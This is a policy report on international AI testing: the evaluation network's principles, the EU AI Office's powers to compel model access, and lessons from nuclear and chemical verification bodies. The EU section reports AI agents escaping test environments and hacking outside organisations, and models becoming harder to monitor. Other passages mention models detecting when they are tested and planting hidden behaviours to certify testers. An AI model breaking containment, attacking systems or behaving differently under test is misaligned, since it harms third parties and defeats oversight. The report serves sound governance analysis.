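The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise. It has since concentrated on writing down what its members agree on. In February 2026 it listed eight principles, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. They should match their elicitation effort to that purpose, check the quality of their results, state their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Their reports should give each test its own account, with headline findings that a non-specialist can follow.

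Most of this is uncontroversial, though the exercises show that experienced institutes can still get it wrong. The five questions that members left open are harder:

- Must every test start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money, time and staff are short?
- Which details of a test should they publish, and which should they keep secret?
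- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it?

Three members had published their own answers by July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. France advised evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, and to begin with light tests. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help people build weapons or break safeguards. Singapore discussed how to build realistic tests of whole systems. The Network has not adopted these institutes' views as common rules.

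The Network's first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), coincided with the Seoul meeting and is for independent evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. Much of the advice would have prevented problems in the joint exercises. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep complete logs, including those of any AI judge, and record the exact version of the model and the code, the company that hosted the model, the prompts, and every setting. They should check a sample of the judge's marks against those of people. Like the UK institute, they should keep the questions they use for tuning separate from those they use for scoring. A handful of questions are for exploring, typically 70–80% are for improving the prompts, and the rest are for the final score.

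An evaluator who follows all this advice may still not get the same answers twice. A model's output can vary even with randomness set to zero, and two hosting companies can offer models under the same name that have materially different abilities. Institutes that want to compare results therefore need several runs and an agreed margin of error.

The guidance excludes several methods that national institutes rely on for the most serious risks: expert red teaming, studies of how much a model helps people, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, although members named common approaches to interpretation as a priority when they founded the Network. Members have made the most progress on the subjects where they were least likely to disagree. They plan to work on agents next.

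### Agreeing on a method, reproducing a result, accepting it as binding

Suppose Japan tests a model and finds that it completes a certain cyberattack in 20% of attempts. If Canada would have run the test in the same way, the two countries agree on a method. If Canada runs the test and also gets about 20%, it has reproduced the result. If Canada must restrict the model because of Japan's finding, without repeating the test, it has accepted the result as binding.

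The Network has shown that institutes can agree on a method, at least for tests that a computer can mark, and the 2026 documents are good evidence of this. The February 2025 exercise shows that agreeing beforehand saves work. The signatories of the Paris declaration of November 2026 also value the Network's work.

The network has much less evidence of reproducing results. The best case is the maths test, where three institutes' final scores were within 1.6 points of each other. If the published margins are standard errors, the remaining gap between Britain and the United States is about twice its standard error, so it may not be due to chance. Singapore also corrected its score after the teams had compared results. Comparing results was the right way to find an error, but agreement is weaker evidence when institutes have seen each other's answers. In the later exercises, members mostly divided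 the work, so they covered more languages and settings but fewer results had a second check. Japan and Australia did rerun the tests in their languages in February 2025, to see whether a different computing environment changed the outcome.

The maths test was also an easy case, because each problem has one correct answer and anyone can obtain the model. Nothing published suggests that the Network has jointly tested an unreleased model. When people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, two countries may follow the same instructions and still disagree, as the French and English markers did. More detailed marking guides would help, but they cannot remove differences in law or in what a society considers acceptable.

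No member has agreed to treat another's results as binding. Membership does not guarantee access to models either. The United States and Britain both belonged to the Network when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. Treaty inspectorates have to certify the laboratories whose results they rely on, and the Network has no equivalent process. Its record therefore provides only modest support for proposals to have the institutes audit compliance with a treaty.

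### Whether to strengthen the Network

CSIS argued before the launch that the Network needed clear goals, deadlines and working arrangements, which might include a leadership structure, research exchanges and shared platforms. Cooperation takes staff time, and the few officials who understand AI already have many international meetings to attend. Without a plan, institutes may duplicate each other's research. CSIS also warned that if ten jurisdictions each required proof of safety by a different measure, the differences could become trade barriers.

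Events have partly supported this argument. The exercises had definite tasks and dates, and they produced most of what the Network has learned. But the Network has not run one publicly for more than a year, and agents have become far more capable in that time. The models in the July 2025 exercise abandoned or lost track of hacking tasks that current systems would complete easily. The Network is falling behind developers, who are releasing agents that can work for days while it publishes guidance on marking question sets.

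The Network's informality may keep its members together. The United States has declined to endorse the International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel, yet it remains in the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting. Membership obliges it to do almost nothing and gives it a say in methods that other countries may apply to American companies. CSIS made a similar point in 2024, noting that the EU might draw on the Network's work when writing its code of practice for developers, most of them American. A rule that members must accept each other's results would make membership less attractive to the United States, because an administration that objects to foreign regulation would be unlikely to let a test in Paris or Nairobi decide whether an American model could go on sale.

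This does not prove that the United States would leave the Network if it were made stronger, since nobody has asked it. Members can also stay in the Network without joining its exercises, as the list of participants in the third exercise shows. The other members had models to test, so they could complete that exercise without the power to compel anyone to join. They would find it much harder to test unreleased American models without American help.

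Members could make the Network considerably more useful without giving it any power over them. Two or three institutes could test the same model separately, using a plan published beforehand, and reveal their scores only when all had finished. They could name the model and publish the logs wherever this was safe. This would take staff time, but it would show how far one country's test can substitute for another's, and no government would have to act on the results. Governments that wanted to go further could agree among themselves to accept certain results, starting with tests that have clear right answers. The EU, France and any other willing members could do this without waiting for all ten to agree.

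## The EU AI Office: model testing backed by law

Members of the Network test models that developers publish or give them. Since 2 August 2026 one member, the European Union, has also been able to order a developer to open a model to its testers. The power belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Testing under those rules is compliance testing, which means testing a model to decide whether its developer has met a legal duty.

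The EU therefore falls between voluntary testing and treaty verification. The Office acts for 27 states and can check companies without an invitation, but it does not check governments. Its record is short. By early December 2026 the Commission had used the new powers to ask questions, but it appears not to have ordered any compulsory tests.

### From a letter to a recall

The rules cover models that, in the European Commission's summary, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, and the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control and cyber offence as examples.

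Enforcement normally starts with a letter. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The letter must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the letter.

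*Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model if the company's answers did not settle whether the company complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, but it does not need the Board's consent. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

A right to test a model is of little use if the testers see only what an ordinary customer sees. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Its testers may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. They can have every level of access that the company's own staff have, and the company may not impose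 limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. The UK institute wants much the same things but has to negotiate for them.

If the results are bad, *Article 93* lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is more drastic but only has to meet the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate, although a court would probably expect strong evidence anyway. A company can avoid a demand by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In an emergency, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market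 on a preliminary finding that the company broke the rules.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company for failing to give access to a model without having to show that the model was dangerous.

A company that valued its secrets at more than 3% of turnover could pay the fine and still refuse to let testers examine the model. The Commission's remaining option would be to bar the model from the European market. None of the four articles gives officials the right to enter and search a building.

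### A panel that can raise an alert

The EU deliberately connected its scientists to enforcement, whereas the co-chairs of the UN panel declined to recommend policies because they wanted to keep their evidence out of politics. The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the AI Act's scientific panel, with at most three from any country. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. Bengio is a member of this panel too.

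Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the most advanced class, which carries extra duties. An alert must set out the facts and the reasons. It needs the support of a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means at least 31 votes if all the seats are filled. The Commission may then use any of its powers to investigate, or do nothing.

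That discretion spares the panel most of the pressure it would face if its warnings led automatically to a ban. The scientists can formally report a danger, and officials whose decisions can be reviewed by a court decide how to respond. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company on its behalf, a right that neither of the international assessments has.

The separation is weaker at one point, because the Commission can appoint members of the panel directly to evaluate a model, without an open call. An expert who voted for an alert could then test the model, and might find it awkward to report that the alert was false. The regulation requires experts to be independent of AI companies, but has no rule about their involvement in the alert. The Commission could easily avoid the problem by choosing somebody else.

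The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, however, its members contributed questions to the Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### The first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. They went to about 30 companies, according to the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, and covered model safety, transparency and copyright. On safety, the Commission asked how providers protect their models, whether they let outsiders test them, and how they monitor them after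 release.

By then several developers had disclosed that their AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

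OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Office some documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has since confirmed the requests and described the questions. It asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

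These requests are official, but the next step is so far only a reported plan. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

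Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can request documents and order access to a model before it opens formal proceedings. It needs proceedings to impose a fine, so opening them would mainly show the companies that it was considering one.

The EU has meanwhile been testing models the way other bodies do, using access that companies volunteer and openly released weights. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the Office had any power to insist. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had received access. Stanciuc's *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. The Office's powers may have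 made companies more willing to cooperate, but the evidence for that is thin. The long wait for Anthropic's model suggests that the prospect of compulsion did little to hurry the company, at least before August.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on them. Article 2 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

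The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Bloomberg's sources suggested that a case might treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the Commission would be punishing poor precautions rather than the research itself.

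Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". Such a law is hard to apply to a model that has broken into computers but has not been sold. The wording on real-world testing does not settle the matter either. An agent that escapes from a simulation is certainly operating in the real world, but its developer could argue that an accidental escape does not count as testing.

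The Commission's case looks strongest where a company later sold the same model in Europe. A provider that has to assess a model's risks should presumably have to include what the model did in the laboratory. The case is weakest for a model that a company builds and keeps for its own use, because the Commission cannot recall a product that was never on sale. The company can also say that it has shut the model down and now uses another, as the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit pointed out to Soares. Pandit would like regulators to say what precautions they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has fixed the problem. Such precautions would do more than a recall to prevent another escape.

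No court has ruled on the question. An international body's power to oversee a model should not depend on the model being sold, because a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it.

### What another testing body could borrow

The EU has shown that many governments can write a shared power to compel testing into law, with rules on access more detailed than anything the national institutes have published. But the 27 member states already had common institutions whose law binds companies directly. A new international body would have to persuade each member to pass legislation giving its orders legal force, and could not compel companies in that country until then.

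The power also depends on the size of the market, because developers comply in order to sell to Europeans. A group of small economies could not count on that. Even the EU's power is untested against a determined American government. If the White House asked companies to withhold models from the Commission, as it did with the UK institute, they would have to defy either Washington or Brussels, and nobody knows which they would choose.

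Companies that are compelled to cooperate may give testers less of the help that willing companies give, such as advice on getting the best out of a model. The Commission can demand access and truthful answers, but it can hardly make a company eager to help, especially when what the testers find may lead to a fine. Companies may also become less open about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer incidents themselves, and both may now be investigated. The Act does make incident reports compulsory, but Soares notes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another escape, in May.

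Staffing is another problem. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is little more than one for each company that received a letter in August. The UK institute has a much larger technical staff, though it has no rules to enforce. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the Office has the powers it needs but lacks the resources and political backing to use them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

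Outside experts could fill part of the gap. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous twelve months. This precaution is sensible, but it could count against some of the most experienced private testers, because developers are their customers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Before fining a company, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply, and let it see the file on request. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct was continuing, within five years of its end.

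These protections will slow enforcement and raise the standard a test has to meet. When two institutes get different scores because their instructions differed, as in the Network's first joint exercise, the teams can discuss the discrepancy and continue their work. In a compliance case, the company's lawyers would use it to challenge the result in court. Any body whose results carry penalties will need methods that can withstand such challenges, and probably a court or tribunal to hear them.

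Very little of this helps with checking states. If a company defies the Commission, it faces binding court rulings and the loss of a very large market, but a state that defies a treaty body can dispute its authority or leave the treaty, and the other parties cannot order anything like a recall. The Office has also never had to search for something a government was hiding. The Act excludes AI systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so the Office would have no right to inspect a model that a member state secretly trained for its army.

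## Nuclear and chemical treaties: how verification bodies work

The EU can order a company to open a model to testers, but no AI body has inspected a government. Several older organisations were set up to check on governments. The IAEA checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. A commission in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions, in preparation for a full ban on nuclear tests. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged chemical attacks.

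All three treaties separate the people who gather evidence from those who judge it, and neither group has much power to punish anyone.

| | Who gathers the evidence | Who judges it | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Its inspectors, starting from what states report | Its Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit | The UN Security Council and individual states |
| Test-ban commission | A network of sensors and a data centre | Each state for itself | Individual states and the Security Council |
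| OPCW | Its inspectors and the laboratories it certifies | The member states | The members, who can suspend a state's privileges, and the Security Council |

### The IAEA's bookkeeping

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars states without nuclear weapons from making them and requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. The agency tracks the material rather than looking for finished bombs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that both are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive.

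The process starts when a state formally declares what nuclear material it has and where. To keep the accounts, plant operators divide each plant into areas, record whatever enters or leaves each area, and periodically count what is there. The state sends the IAEA a balance for each area within 30 days of the count. It also reports the plant's design, and inspectors check the building against it.

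The balance is a simple subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operators count 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

In a store of sealed fuel rods, the discrepancy between recorded and measured material should be zero. In a plant that handles powder or liquid, some discrepancy is normal, because measurements are imperfect and material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors must then judge whether the discrepancy is larger than measurement error can explain. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA puts the expected error at a plutonium reprocessing plant at about 1%. For a plant that handles 800 kg a year, this comes to 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors cannot tell from accounting alone whether such a plant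 is losing material to a weapons programme, so the agency also uses seals, cameras and its own instruments.

The agency calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. For uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched, and 75 kg if it is less enriched and so needs more processing before use in a weapon.

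How quickly a state could make nuclear material into a weapon matters as well as how much material it has. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit more often where the material is closer to usable, usually every one, three or twelve months. Baker reports criticism that this schedule is outdated because modern plants enrich uranium much faster.

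These numbers were a compromise between physics and practicality. An advisory group proposed the first detection goals in 1977, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the group offered them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Several are still in use. An AI treaty would also need a threshold, perhaps an amount of computing power, but a provisional figure would not last nearly as long. Unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, the computing power needed to reach a given ability keeps falling as algorithms improve.

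### How many containers to check

An inspection involves a good deal of simple work. Inspectors count items, measure them with tape measures and tip cans to judge their weight. They use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to catch subtler cheating. But they rarely have time to check everything, so the IAEA uses a formula to decide how many containers in a group to examine:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

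Here N is the number of containers, d is the number a state would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the chance of missing every falsified container that the agency accepts. Inspectors round the result, n, up to a whole number.

Suppose a store has 200 cans, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium. To steal 8 kg, a state would have to empty ten cans and fill them with something else. The agency accepts a 10% chance of missing all ten. The tenth root of 0.1 is about 0.7943, so the required sample is 200 × (1 − 0.7943), or about 41.1 cans, which inspectors round up to 42.

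The formula comes from the probability that inspectors miss every falsified can. If they choose n of the 200 cans at random, they miss any given can with a probability of 1 − n/200, and all ten falsified cans with a probability of about (1 − n/200)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.1 and solving for n gives the formula. It is an approximation because each can the inspectors choose changes the odds for the rest. Krieger and Burr, two statisticians at the agency, examined its accuracy in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. In this example the exact answer is 41, so inspectors who use the approximation check one more can than they need to.

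The number of cans inspectors must check depends heavily on d. If a single can held a whole significant quantity, they would have to check 180 of the 200. The number also depends on the agency's target chance of detection, which is commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. In the original example, these targets mean checking 5, 14 or 42 cans.

A state could also take a little from every can. Removing 40 g from each of the 200 would yield the same 8 kg but leave each can only 5% short, too little for inspectors to notice by tipping it. The agency therefore divides its sample between quick checks for missing contents and slower, more precise measurements that can reveal a small shortfall.

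Sampling cans of plutonium is easier than testing AI models in two ways. Inspectors know how many cans there are and what fraction they have checked, while a model's users can make an unlimited variety of requests. A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. But the 10% figure holds only if the list of 200 cans is complete, because a can in a building that the state never declared has no chance of being in the sample.

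### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to open its facilities, and inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Part of it was close to the research buildings they had been visiting for years.

The inspectors' job under the agreement with Iraq was mainly to check declared material, and they had done so accurately. In the agency's terms, they had verified that the declaration was correct, meaning that the listed material was where Iraq said it was, but not that the declaration was complete.

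In 1993 the IAEA began reforms that led in 1997 to a model for a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including nuclear research, the manufacture of related equipment, and certain exports. Inspectors can visit many more places and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of nuclear material. The IAEA also uses satellite images, trade records and tips from national intelligence agencies, although governments choose what to pass on and some of it may be wrong.

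Declarations are useful even when they are false, because a state has to keep a detailed lie consistent. Baker gives the example of Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of the mineral barite. The government told inspectors that the barite was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. The Syrian agency had also stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed.

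The Additional Protocol also allows the IAEA to conclude that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities, provided the state has a protocol in force and the evaluation raises no concerns. The agency first drew this "broader conclusion" in 1999. Its conclusions about other states must be narrower.

Baker finds that the strengthened system has had no known major failures and that it detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging, but undetected violations can't be counted, and a state that plans to cheat can decline the additional protocol. Many states have not accepted one. Roberts is less impressed, noting in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency itself detected the violation in only one of the cases under review, North Korea. Both judgements can hold because inspectors often depended on others to tell them where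 to look.

Even perfect access to declared data centres would cover only the easier half of an AI inspectorate's job. To search for undeclared ones, it would need intelligence, trade data and the right to visit undeclared sites. States might not grant all this at the start. According to Baker, each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and it took Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon to persuade governments to improve the IAEA's system.

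### Iran: findings without enforcement

Each year, the IAEA evaluates everything it knows about a state. It can report a problem without proof of a bomb programme, by saying that it is unable to verify compliance. The Board of Governors, which is made up of governments, then decides whether to make a formal finding of non-compliance.

Iran's case shows how long political action can take after inspectors report a problem. Whistleblowers revealed the country's secret nuclear work in the early 2000s, and inspectors then investigated and reported their findings. The Board declared Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, but did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006, after talks had failed and Iran had restarted work on enrichment. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) traces how the sanctions led to negotiations and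 eventually to a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for an end to sanctions.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but the Trump administration thought the limits were too weak. Inspectors' reports, whether critical or favorable, were not enough on their own to bring about the agreement or preserve it.

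On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed nuclear sites later that month. In September the UN's old sanctions returned under a clause that stopped any one permanent member of the Security Council from blocking them, though Russia and China disputed that their return was valid. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since the strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

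A year later the Board was still demanding access and an account of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, but it did not report Iran to the Security Council (Associated Press, in Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). By 9 September 2026, about 15 months after the finding, it had passed a resolution doing so. Iran's government responded by blaming the standoff on American and Israeli aggression, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime*, 2026).

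Inspectors raised the alarm in 2025. Governments then chose a response outside the agency's control, and as a result the agency lost access to the most important sites. A future AI inspectorate could face a similar loss if a state came to believe that declaring its data centres would help an enemy target them.

The OPCW has the same difficulty with enforcement. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaching the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, prevented anything stronger. The United States and China, the two countries whose compliance with an AI treaty would matter most, also have vetoes, so each could block action against itself if the treaty sent its hardest cases to the Council.

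### How seismologists prepared for a test ban

The international data centre for the nuclear test ban makes no findings against states. It also has the longest history of scientists working together before there was a treaty to verify, so it is the best available evidence that technical cooperation can grow into verification.

In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool data from their earthquake stations to detect underground nuclear tests. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, much as an earthquake does, and stations thousands of kilometres away can record them. Analysts can tell where and when the event happened by comparing the waves' arrival times at several stations, but it is harder to distinguish a small explosion from a small earthquake.

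The group held three large trials. In 1984 the participants mainly exchanged summaries of their seismic signals, such as when each wave arrived and how strong it was. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, which experimental data centres in Moscow, Washington, Stockholm and Canberra processed. The third trial began in full in January 1995, with one prototype data centre near Washington in place of the four. It was running while diplomats in Geneva negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. The negotiators could therefore write into the treaty a monitoring system that closely resembled one already in operation.

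Baker reports that today's network has about 300 stations. Some detect waves in the ground, the oceans or the air, and others collect radioactive traces. They send their data to an international data centre in Vienna, which locates each event, filters out many that are clearly natural, and gives member states its analysis and the original data. Under the treaty, the states rather than the centre make the final judgement about what an event was.

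When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, for example, stations around the world recorded the shock, and one in northern Canada later picked up radioactive gas. The data centre supplied the evidence, and governments called it a nuclear test. This arrangement lets a small country check a large one's accusations without its own satellites or spies. It also protects the centre's staff from pressure to reach a convenient verdict. But two governments can announce opposite conclusions from the same data.

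The seismologists' success depended on several conditions that an AI body could not take for granted. Most obviously, shock waves cross borders, so other countries can monitor a state that refuses all cooperation. Training an AI model sends out no comparable signal. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that a satellite may detect, but neither shows what the computers are doing.

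The group also included the states that most needed checking. Soviet and American scientists worked in it during the Cold War, and by 1991 each country was running one of the data centres. The International Network's joint exercises on AI resemble the 1984 trial in some ways, but China does not take part in them.

The trials did not produce a treaty by themselves, even with both superpowers involved. The group worked for about 18 years before negotiations on the final text began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. The scientists' work did not make governments want a ban, but it meant they had a verification method ready when they did, and it probably removed an excuse for delay.

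The treaty then named the stations, required states to host them and created a permanent organisation funded by its members, none of which a trial could do. It also provided for inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event if at least 30 of the 51 states on the organisation's executive council agree.

The monitoring network has run for decades without the on-site inspections that would settle its most doubtful cases, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries. Baker counted eight holdouts in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents argued, among other things, that small tests could escape detection. AI scientists could achieve much of what the seismologists did and still have to wait for a political opportunity.

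### Laboratories that have to keep passing

Chemical inspectors, like the AI institutes, need countries to trust each other's test results. If samples from an alleged attack go to a laboratory in one of the accusing countries, the accused state will dismiss the findings. The OPCW therefore certifies laboratories in many countries and keeps testing them.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) gives the rules for designated laboratories. A laboratory needs accreditation to an international quality standard for this kind of analysis. It must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests and passed its three most recent ones, with either three As or two As and a B. It normally has to enter at least one test a year. A laboratory that does badly can be suspended or lose its designation, and in either case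 the OPCW stops sending it real samples.

For each test, one laboratory prepares samples that imitate a real investigation and another marks the answers. Britain's defence laboratory prepared the samples for the 56th test, and 27 laboratories from 22 states signed up to take it (OPCW, 2025). Nobody tells the participants which chemicals to look for, and the range of possibilities is practically unlimited. They have 15 days to report after opening the samples, as one of the British scientists explains in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. In the 56th test, they had two weeks after seeing the preliminary results to comment and say whether they accepted their grades.

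In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, with four suspended. It included two each from the United States, Russia and China, and one from Iran. The grades probably did not follow diplomatic alliances, since the Iranian laboratory had earned grades in the A range in its last three tests, while laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania had each received at least one C or D in their last three.

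An accurate analysis is no use if somebody has swapped the sample, so the OPCW requires a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held a sample from collection to analysis. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* lists this record-keeping among the skills that the proficiency tests cover. The organisation does not reveal which laboratories work on a case, and the treaty requires at least two of them to analyse each sample that leaves the site.

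A laboratory working on a real case receives a sample, a control and a blank in three unmarked containers. Staff who wanted to fake a result would find it much harder without knowing which container held the sample. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, which describes a trial run at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, contrasts the unmarked containers with official tests of the time, which identified the blank.

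The laboratory determines only what the containers hold, not where the sample came from, who released the chemical or whether a state broke the treaty. Inspectors investigate the sample's origin, and states draw the political conclusions.

The most realistic role for national AI institutes in a future treaty is probably as its laboratories. They could test models that inspectors had obtained and traced, without becoming inspectors themselves. An international body could certify the institutes in a similar way, by planting a hidden behaviour in a model, sending copies to every institute and checking which of them found it.

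The comparison has limits. Sarin is the same molecule in every laboratory, whereas a model's score changes with the prompts, the tools and the testers' skill, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Custody also differs, because inspectors can easily confirm that two copies of a model are identical by comparing digital fingerprints, which is impossible with soil samples, although the state might still be running a different model.

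### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

Wasil sees value in an "IAEA for AI" because international inspectors can give governments information that they would not accept from a rival. But the IAEA depends on powerful states for enforcement, and their attitudes change. Wasil suggests that an AI agreement only needs to last long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems.

Many critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different for the analogy to hold. As Hatz summarises their case, AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and develops fast and unpredictably. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

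Baker would make detection easier by focusing on the specialised chips used to train the most advanced models. Training takes thousands of these chips, which inspectors can count, and the chips could contain mechanisms for checking how people use them. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

This argument is persuasive for large training runs, but much less so for what happens after training. If a state steals 8 kg of plutonium from a store, a material balance can show that 8 kg is missing. It would show no loss if a state copied a finished model, because the original would still be there.

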